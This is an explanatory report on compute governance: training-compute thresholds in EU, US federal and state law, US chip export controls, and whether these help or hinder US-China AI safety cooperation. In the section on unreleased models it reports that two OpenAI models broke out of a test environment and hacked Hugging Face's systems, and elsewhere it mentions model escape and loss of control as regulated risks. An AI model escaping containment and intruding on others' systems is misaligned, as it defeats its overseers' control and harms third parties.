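# Compute governance instruments and their effect on international AI safety cooperation

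## Why governments regulate AI through computing power

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through computing power, or compute. Compute means both the calculations used to train or run an AI model and the chips that perform them. Governments rely mainly on two instruments. A training-compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a model's developer takes on legal duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model for dangerous abilities. An export control requires a government licence to send goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The United States has applied export controls to advanced AI chips since October 2022, chiefly to keep them from China.

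People disagree about whether these instruments help or hinder cooperation between the United States and China on the dangers of AI. Their disagreement is partly about why governments chose to regulate hardware.

### What a training run uses

An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In training, computers feed the model examples, measure its error, nudge the numbers so that the error shrinks, and repeat. All of this is arithmetic. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses:

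total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

The share achieved is always below one, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). A chip like Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is rated at roughly 10^15 operations per second for training, so a cluster at the reporting threshold holds about 100,000 of them. If the chips reach 40 per cent of their rated speed (the true share varies from run to run),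 the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and takes 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. With 20,000 chips, the same run would take nearly five months.

Developers pay for more computing power because the returns have been dependable. Under what are called "scaling laws", a language model's prediction error follows a power law, falling by about the same proportion with each tenfold increase in training compute. These laws predict error on the training task, not success at any particular job, and better algorithms keep weakening the link between compute and ability. Still, the link was strong enough to shape the industry. Sastry and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models has doubled about every six months since 2010. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference by spending more on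 larger clusters. GPT-4 took 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-2 (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

### Who makes the chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips; it had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon and which only the Dutch company ASML builds. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply this memory. TSMC controls essentially all of the capacity for CoWoS, the packaging step that joins the memory to the processor. *AI Chip Components*, by the research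 group Epoch AI, treats wafers, packaging and memory as the three main bottlenecks.

TSMC took 72.5 per cent of global contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9 per cent for Samsung and 5.4 per cent for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). These figures cover all types of chip, so they understate TSMC's share of advanced ones. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each dual-use good covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules among states, has between 6 and 59.

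Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated in a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the AI compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025.

New entrants cannot quickly break up this concentration, since lithography like ASML's took decades and billions of dollars to develop. But the bottlenecks lie in several countries, so no single government controls them all. The Biden administration wanted Japan and the Netherlands to stop their toolmakers from servicing machines already installed in Chinese factories. Both governments were still refusing in early 2025, when the research firm Rhodium Group published *Silent Saboteurs*. Rhodium also judged that SMIC could keep making fairly advanced chips with older lithography equipment.

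### Four properties, and what they are worth

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is better suited to regulation than data, algorithms, human talent or the finished model. Outsiders can detect it, its holders can deny others access to it, its quantity can be measured, and few firms supply it.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of detecting | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
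| Ease of withholding | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Ease of counting | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are the authors' judgements rather than measurements, and each of the high marks for compute needs some qualification.

Large clusters can be detected because they are industrial facilities. By one estimate, 20,000 H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. At that rate, the 100,000-chip cluster in the example above would draw over 125. Such a site needs permits, a power connection and cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. But nobody can tell from the air whether the chips inside are training a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability yet reached) or serving search results. Most large data centres hold general-purpose machines,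 and a determined state could build one underground.

Computing power is easier to withhold than data or algorithms, because a chip can do only one user's work at a time and whoever has it can unplug it. Once somebody publishes a method, others can copy it for free and no authority can recall it, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. The same is true of trained models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that US chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

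Whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, but a government that controls exports usually doesn't possess the chip and acts only once, at the sale. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), export controls assume that after the sale somebody can verify who uses a chip and for what, detect diversion (the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country the rules forbid), and stop a barred customer from renting equivalent computing power over a network or wiring together many weaker chips. The controls themselves don't provide any of these abilities.

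Computing power is easy to count in principle. Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their rated speeds, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. In practice, a cloud company knows its own inventory, but outsiders have to work from financial reports and news coverage, and most of the 90 per cent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. Rival states are in the same position as other outsiders, except that they have better satellites. Even so, computing power is better suited to regulation than talent, which has no agreed unit and which a free society should hesitate to ration.

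Another advantage is that a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, whereas people often discover what a model can do only after training, sometimes only after release. Belfield says this is why governments accept compute as a stand-in for risk, although they would rather regulate dangerous abilities directly. Sastry and colleagues add that rules on the use of finished models would come too late for the worst cases, because a single copy runs on little hardware and thieves can steal the file. Training, by contrast, is a large, expensive activity confined to a few companies.

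### Seeing, allocating, enforcing

According to Sastry and colleagues, regulators can use controls on computing power for three purposes. The first is to see who is training which AI models. Reporting duties help with this, as do "know your customer" rules for cloud companies, which rent chips to developers without necessarily knowing what they do with them. Visibility also matters between states, since a government is unlikely to sign an agreement if it could not detect violations.

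Allocation means influencing who gets the chips, either by supporting access or by denying it. The United States and Britain have set up public computing resources for academic researchers, and both the US and the EU subsidise chip factories. Export controls deny chips to certain buyers.

Finally, governments can use control over chips to enforce safety rules. A regulator could make access to large numbers of chips conditional on obeying those rules, or require features in the chip itself that stop it from joining an unauthorised cluster. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, notes that nobody has tested such features at scale, and that the United States and China would both have to accept them before they could be used to enforce a treaty.

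The same action can fall under more than one of these headings. A government that refuses chips to a company for breaking a safety rule is both allocating computing power and enforcing the rule. Refusing chips to every company from one country, regardless of their conduct, is only allocation and gives no one a reason to behave more safely.

### Three motives

Governments have three reasons to control compute. They may want to prevent accidents and misuse, such as a model escaping its developers' control or helping a terrorist design a pathogen. They may also want to deny a rival military capability, or to keep a commercial lead. The distinction matters because rivals can share the safety motive but not the other two, since they have no common interest in, for example, American dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which favours a hard-headed national-security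 approach, treats rival states, terrorists and loss of control as separate threats. It argues that all nations have an interest in keeping AI chips away from "rogue actors", much as they once did with uranium.

Governments set training thresholds mostly for safety reasons. The title of Executive Order 14110 included the words "safe, secure, and trustworthy," and the order required American companies to report frontier training runs to the US government, along with the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the reporting threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one. The lower threshold makes much more sense as a precaution against engineered disease than as a measure against a rival's army. The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties, which concern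 safety tests and serious incidents, on general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP.

The separation is not perfect, because the executive order also covered foreign customers who rented large amounts of American compute. Analysts had proposed that provision to address a gap in the chip controls.

The official case for chip controls is different. On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers US export controls, announced a rule on remote access, which means renting computing power over a network from chips in another country. BIS (2026) described the United States as "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" while keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. The statement gives both military and commercial motives but does not mention accidents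 or loss of control. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, which also suggests that its motives were military and commercial.

Outside analysts describe the aim more bluntly. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) places the rule in a larger effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier models, civilian as well as military. Rhodium inferred a commercial aim from the design of the AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the government never enforced. In its view, the framework was meant to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could offer an alternative. The inference is reasonable, given that the framework required American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing capacity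 in the United States.

Official statements show how a government justifies a policy, which may differ from why its officials wanted it. The two instruments also share an origin. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 Cairo Review essay that opposes the controls, traces them to AI safety circles. According to the essay, people there first thought of compute as a way to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI, then narrowed their concern to China during 2021 and 2022. If that is right, some supporters of chip controls sincerely regard them as a safety measure. Beijing has little reason to see them that way, since the rules classify buyers by country rather than by how carefully they build models.

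### What cooperation would consist of

Safety cooperation between rival states means work to lower AI risks that threaten both. It has four steps, each more demanding than the last. The first is talks, in which officials discuss the risks and perhaps set up a hotline, and neither side reveals much. In the second, the states exchange warnings about incidents, results of safety tests and the locations of large data centres. The third is joint research, in which scientists from both countries work on the same problem, such as how to test whether a model can help somebody build a biological weapon, and each side learns something about the other's methods. The fourth is verified limits, in which both states accept a restriction, such as a ceiling on the size of training runs, and each can check that the other complies.

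States can take the steps in any order and stop after any of them. A hotline is worth having even if no further steps follow. But the steps have different requirements, and a chip control could easily hinder one while helping another.

### Two opposed hypotheses

On one view, chip controls destroy the trust that cooperation needs. The Cairo Review puts this most strongly, arguing that US policy has already "blocked" progress towards an international safety regime and that no guardrails can be globally acceptable without China. On this view, the controls feed a self-reinforcing race. Beijing takes them as a sign that Washington means to hold back Chinese technology, and officials on both sides come to believe that whoever builds superhuman AI first will gain a decisive advantage. Each side then has reason to hurry, to keep its best work secret, and at the extreme to consider attacking the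 other's data centres or, in China's case, moving against Taiwan. A Chinese official who believes all this will naturally suspect that an American safety proposal is another attempt to slow China down.

The essay offers this diagnosis without testing it, and one of its own details weakens the strong version. In February 2025, more than two years into the controls, its author attended a closed-door meeting in Paris at which China presented a new network of AI safety organisations. Chinese interest in safety work had therefore survived the controls, but the anecdote cannot show whether it would have led further without them.

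The opposing hypothesis is that controls make cooperation possible, and it has two forms. The first is that controls gain time. If the rival is further behind, the leader can be more careful, and diplomats have longer to work before either side has something dangerous. Rhodium's doubts apply here, because the time gained shrinks as Chinese chipmakers improve.

The other form concerns bargaining power. Belfield proposes an agreement under which only countries with certified safety rules may import state-of-the-art chips, so that access to chips rewards joining. The agreement would be modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and build on existing export controls. The Cairo Review quotes a tougher version, in which isolated adversaries eventually find themselves "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world", and predicts a "rude awakening" for anyone who counts on this.

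The bargain works only if the rival still wants the chips, which means it cannot yet make good enough ones at home, and if the seller is willing to sell once the rival complies. If no concession can lift a control, the rival has nothing to bargain for, and a control whose declared purpose is to preserve a lead seems to be close to this kind. Belfield's own plan for a joint AI project between the United States and its allies leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of five phases.

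Controls might also help indirectly, because enforcing them requires ways to find out where chips are and who uses them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that the same methods could help monitor a future international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also lists chip tracking and flexible export controls among the preparations for a treaty, along with hotlines between American and Chinese officials. The Cairo Review could still be right about trust, because controls may harm talks and joint research even while they lead to the tools that verified limits would require.

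### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Relations between Washington and Beijing would have been poor without any chip rule. The two governments quarrel over Taiwan, and by May 2025 China had answered American controls with restrictions on critical minerals, so that each measure became a cause of the next. Distrust also leads to export controls as well as resulting from them, and a breakthrough such as the release of a strong Chinese model can prompt calls for both tighter controls and safety talks in the same week. The first broad controls date from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and Britain launched the series of AI safety summits in 2023, so nearly all diplomacy about frontier AI has taken place with the controls already in force. There is also no second pair of AI superpowers, without chip controls, to compare with. The trust hypothesis predicts a fall in cooperation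 after a new rule, but a general worsening of relations would produce the same fall. An agreement reached under pressure might also have come sooner without the pressure.

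## What the legal texts say: thresholds on training compute

Before a training-compute threshold can bind anyone, somebody has to count the compute. Multiplying chips by speed and time works, but usually only the developer and its cloud provider have the records. An outsider who knows how large a model is and how much text went into it can use a simpler estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

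The parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and the tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. The estimate leaves out some of the arithmetic that relates tokens to one another, which adds little unless the texts are very long.

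The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and well under half the American threshold of 10^26. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

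The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so the smaller number goes into the formula. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the result is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a third of the EU threshold, though the model came close to the best American ones of its day.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two training compute thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. Its provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks,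 report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections. The provider must give this notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the higher threshold, which can be well before training ends.

The higher threshold creates only a presumption. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider of a model above the threshold can contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk.

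These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The Commission asked how developers keep people, or an AI, from stealing a model, and how much access they give to outside evaluators, according to the commissioner's account in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

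The Act's definition excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, argues that this leaves unclear whether the safety duties cover a model still in internal testing. This gap matters in practice, because in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

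### The United States

The federal threshold, in Executive Order 14110, lasted less than fifteen months. Developers above the threshold had to give the Commerce Department their red-team results and report current and planned training runs, who held the finished model and how they protected it from theft. Owners of very large clusters had to report their location and total computing power. The figure of 10^26 was meant to apply only until the department wrote a better technical definition. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when the order was revoked.

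California adopted the same threshold in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, and the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* also requires them to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. This last duty addresses some of what the European definition leaves uncertain.

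All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days. The law defines catastrophic risk by outcome, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the cases: death or serious injury (with a threshold of 50 people), $1 billion in damage, expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human involvement, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

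The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it in December and signed amendments to it on 27 March 2026. It does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The first version covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The final version uses California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework, file disclosures and report incidents. The state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

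| | Line (operations) | What crossing it triggers | Who receives the reports | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | European Commission | In force; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | Reports on training runs, security and red-team tests | US Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
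| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Public safety framework, internal-risk summaries, incident reports | Office of Emergency Services, and the public | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Public safety framework, disclosures, incident reports | Department of Financial Services, and the public | Takes effect January 2027 |

The federal government may challenge both state laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

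### China

China regulates AI by what a service does and whom it reaches. Since August 2023 a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public has had to follow rules on content, training data and users' rights. If the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. These duties can apply to a popular chatbot even if it runs on a small model, but they do not apply to a model that stays inside a laboratory, however large it is.

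Chinese policymakers have nonetheless considered compute thresholds. Belfield counts a draft for a national AI law among the proposals that tie scrutiny to training compute. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024, recommended registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacity passes "a certain threshold", but it gave no number. No Chinese law yet contains a threshold that another country could match.

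### What the count misses

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that more training compute means more dangerous abilities. Better algorithms are one of several developments that have weakened that link. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, it falls tenfold in 27 months. A model that took 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, when President Biden signed his order would have taken 10^25, the European threshold, by early 2026, even if the American threshold was never amended. The halving time could be anything from 5 to 14 months, so the tenfold drop could take between a year and a half and nearly four years.

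The progress also varied with scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reran older and newer methods at several scales and found that most of the gain came from a change in model design whose advantage grows with the size of the run. Small models improved far more slowly than the average rate implies. This is mildly good news for thresholds, because a developer far below the threshold gains less from new methods than the average suggests. Both estimates cover work only up to 2023, so they exclude the reasoning models that came later.

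Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, gives smaller developers another way up. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens of text, at about two operations per parameter per token, and a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on the result:

writing the text: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP
training on it: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^12 ≈ 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP

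The total is about a tenth of the EU threshold, even if the regulator counts the compute used to generate the text. It excludes the far larger amount of compute used to train the stronger model. New York's first version addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. The amendments removed that clause by adopting California's definition, which doesn't include it. Distillation bears directly on rivalry between countries, since the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

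European and Californian rules both count the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pre-training toward a model's total, which works well when one company does all the training. But a second company can develop a published model further. Under the European Commission's guidelines, that company generally becomes responsible as a provider only if its own work uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company can therefore use a small amount of compute to remove a model's safeguards without taking on new duties, although this change may matter more for safety than another month of pre-training.

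None of the four rules counts compute at the time of use. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it tends to do better on hard problems when it writes more. If a model writes 50,000 tokens instead of 500, it uses about a hundred times as much compute on the question, but its training total stays the same. Two customers may thus get quite different abilities from a model with a single legal classification.

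Finally, regulators rely on developers to report their own training compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, none of the EU, the United States or Britain has set up an independent technical means of checking these reports, or of finding runs that developers leave out or split across reporting boundaries. In November 2026 a group of civil-society organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to build one. In their letter, which Uuk summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), they object that the strictest duties rest on providers' own declarations.

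### A first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept most of this. Belfield argues that a threshold only determines whom to look at more closely. It identifies a few rich companies before they start training and leaves everyone else alone. Evaluations then separate the harmful models from the harmless ones. On this view, a threshold can catch some harmless models and still be useful, provided the evaluations clear them.

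The defence fits the EU's law better than the American ones. In the EU, a provider can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can apply the rules to a model below the threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3. In California, the threshold determines which models count as frontier models, and the state has no power to add one that reached the frontier with less compute. The legislature recognised this problem in *California SB 53* (2025), which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

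Lawmakers can also change the threshold, but they would have to agree on whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, while growing training runs are a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the frontier. Belfield puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Had the largest runs kept doubling every six months after its release in March 2023, they would have reached roughly 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by autumn 2026, some 250 times the EU threshold. The Act requires the Commission to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to change them, but it doesn't specify whether either is a reason to raise or lower them.

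Most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on local firms. It also reported that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who backed a revision combined with a way to rebut the presumption. DeepSeek's success had already led EU policymakers to consider a change, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. But a higher threshold would have left DeepSeek-V3 even further below it, and the Commission would have had to rely on its power of designation to cover the model.

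By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months, and the Commission had still not committed to an update (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. A regulator can update a threshold, but the EU's first attempt has taken well over a year without producing a new number.

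### Thresholds and cooperation

Any agreement to limit training needs a unit that both sides accept, and FLOP is the obvious candidate. California took its threshold from the federal order, and New York took its definition from California. Belfield suggests that an international agency could harmonise national regimes built on the same measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that caps training at 10^24 FLOP, which would have forbidden both Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

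Two governments could agree on the same FLOP threshold and still disagree about whether a model had passed it, because they may count different compute. The EU's total includes compute spent on generating synthetic training data, while California's definition mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data. The governments would also need a way to check each other's figures. The United States and the EU have not yet built one for companies on their own territory, so a system between rivals looks distant. But FLOP does give negotiators some shared vocabulary and working legal definitions to argue over, which is more than they would have for "dangerous capability".

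The EU's law applies to anyone who offers a model in Europe, so it is the closest thing to a test of whether Chinese developers will accept foreign duties of this kind. So far there is little public sign that they do. More than 25 companies signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, but TechInformed found no China-based companies among them. Chinese model makers were also absent from a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which had about 190 signatories by August 2026.

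Signing is optional, so absence from either list breaks no law, but providers must publish a summary of their training data. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab located 39 summaries, and MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with one. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had all recently released models for which the group could find no summary. There were gaps among American companies too, as OpenAI had published a summary for one version of GPT-5.6 but not for another.

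This evidence concerns the lower threshold. Developers of models above 10^25 send notifications and risk assessments to the Commission, not the public, so a search of company websites cannot show whether Chinese developers submit them. Another Huxiu commentary, *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), suggests a reason for caution that has little to do with hostility to safety rules. A Chinese company that commits to the European market may run into China's own restrictions on sending frontier models abroad, while one that stays out faces case-by-case scrutiny and loses its say in how the rules develop.

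China retaliated against the chip controls but appears to have made no comparable protest against a training threshold. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the new duties, including those on loss of human control, without criticism. A neutral news report is weak evidence of a government's view, but there are good reasons to expect China to resent a threshold less than chip controls. The EU's threshold applies to American and Chinese companies alike, and a developer that crosses it must file paperwork and run tests but does not lose access to chips. The part of the American order most likely to offend China was its provision on foreign cloud customers, which singled people out by nationality.

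The silence may also mean that nobody has pressed Beijing to respond. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies across the world but did not name them. A fine on DeepSeek, or an order to withdraw one of Alibaba's models, would test Beijing's attitude much better. The EU is also not China's main rival in AI, and Beijing might view the same duties very differently if Washington imposed them while American chip controls were in force.

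All four rules require developers to report to a domestic regulator or, in the EU's case, to the Commission, and California and New York also require some of the information to be public. The thresholds as now written therefore produce information that states could exchange, but no rule obliges a regulator to pass a confidential report to a rival government. A Chinese official can read an American company's published safety framework but has no right to see its confidential incident reports. The texts cannot show whether these duties have made any developer more careful or any government more willing to talk. That would take records of what companies and diplomats did before and after the rules took effect, and most of the rules have only just begun to apply.

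## What the legal texts say: controls on chip exports and remote access

Training-compute thresholds apply to every developer that crosses them, whatever its nationality. American chip controls depend on how powerful a chip is and where the company seeking it is headquartered. In October 2022 they stopped the sale of a few chips to China. By November 2026 they also covered chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

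### How the rules measure a chip

BIS, the American export-control office, sorts AI chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number it processes. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts, so a manufacturer can't lower it by choosing which precision to report.

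TPP leaves out how fast a chip fetches data from memory and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Memory speed matters especially for running a trained model, because loading the model's parameters often takes longer than calculating with them. The figures below are for the data-centre versions of the chips.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Position on sales to China |
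|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2,000 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | 3,350 | No licence needed until the October 2023 rules |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

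TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, but they are still subject to US export controls. Under the foreign direct product rule, the controls cover an item made abroad if its production depends on certain American technology, software or equipment, as all advanced chipmaking does.

### From link speed to TPP

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration barred Nvidia and AMD from selling their most powerful AI chips to China without a licence. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the policy a landmark in US-China relations in *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later named total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule included link speed because developers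 train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, and slow links leave those chips idle.

A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by designing chips that met only one. It kept the processing power of the A100 and H100, cut the speed of their chip-to-chip links to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

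CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds two misjudgements in the 2022 rule. BIS relied too heavily on link speed, which manufacturers could understate or let customers adjust after the sale. It also underestimated how much a developer could do by combining many weaker chips, which is inefficient but works.

A year later BIS stopped using link speed as a test, according to Access Partnership's *Biden Administration expands semiconductor export restrictions*. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a chip required a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and it had a high "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test keeps designers from avoiding the licence requirement by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each stay under 4,800. Exporters had to notify BIS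 before shipping chips in a band just below these thresholds.

Nvidia designed its next chip for China to fit the new thresholds. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370, and the notification band for a chip of its density began at 2,400. Its memory is faster than the H100's, so it runs models much better than its TPP suggests. A published numerical threshold encourages chipmakers to design products just below it, and each revision of the threshold has led to a new chip.

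The 2023 rules also changed who counted as a Chinese buyer. Since 17 November 2023 an exporter has needed a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that the company's own location makes no difference. A Chinese firm could therefore no longer buy an H100 through a subsidiary in Singapore, though it could still rent one there. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, listed cloud access among the unresolved problems when the rules came out (CNAS (2023)).

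### A worldwide licence that never took effect

In January 2025, BIS tried to deal with third countries all at once through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which extended chip licensing to the whole world, with exceptions for destinations that raised no security concerns. The framework also added a control on the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced unpublished models.

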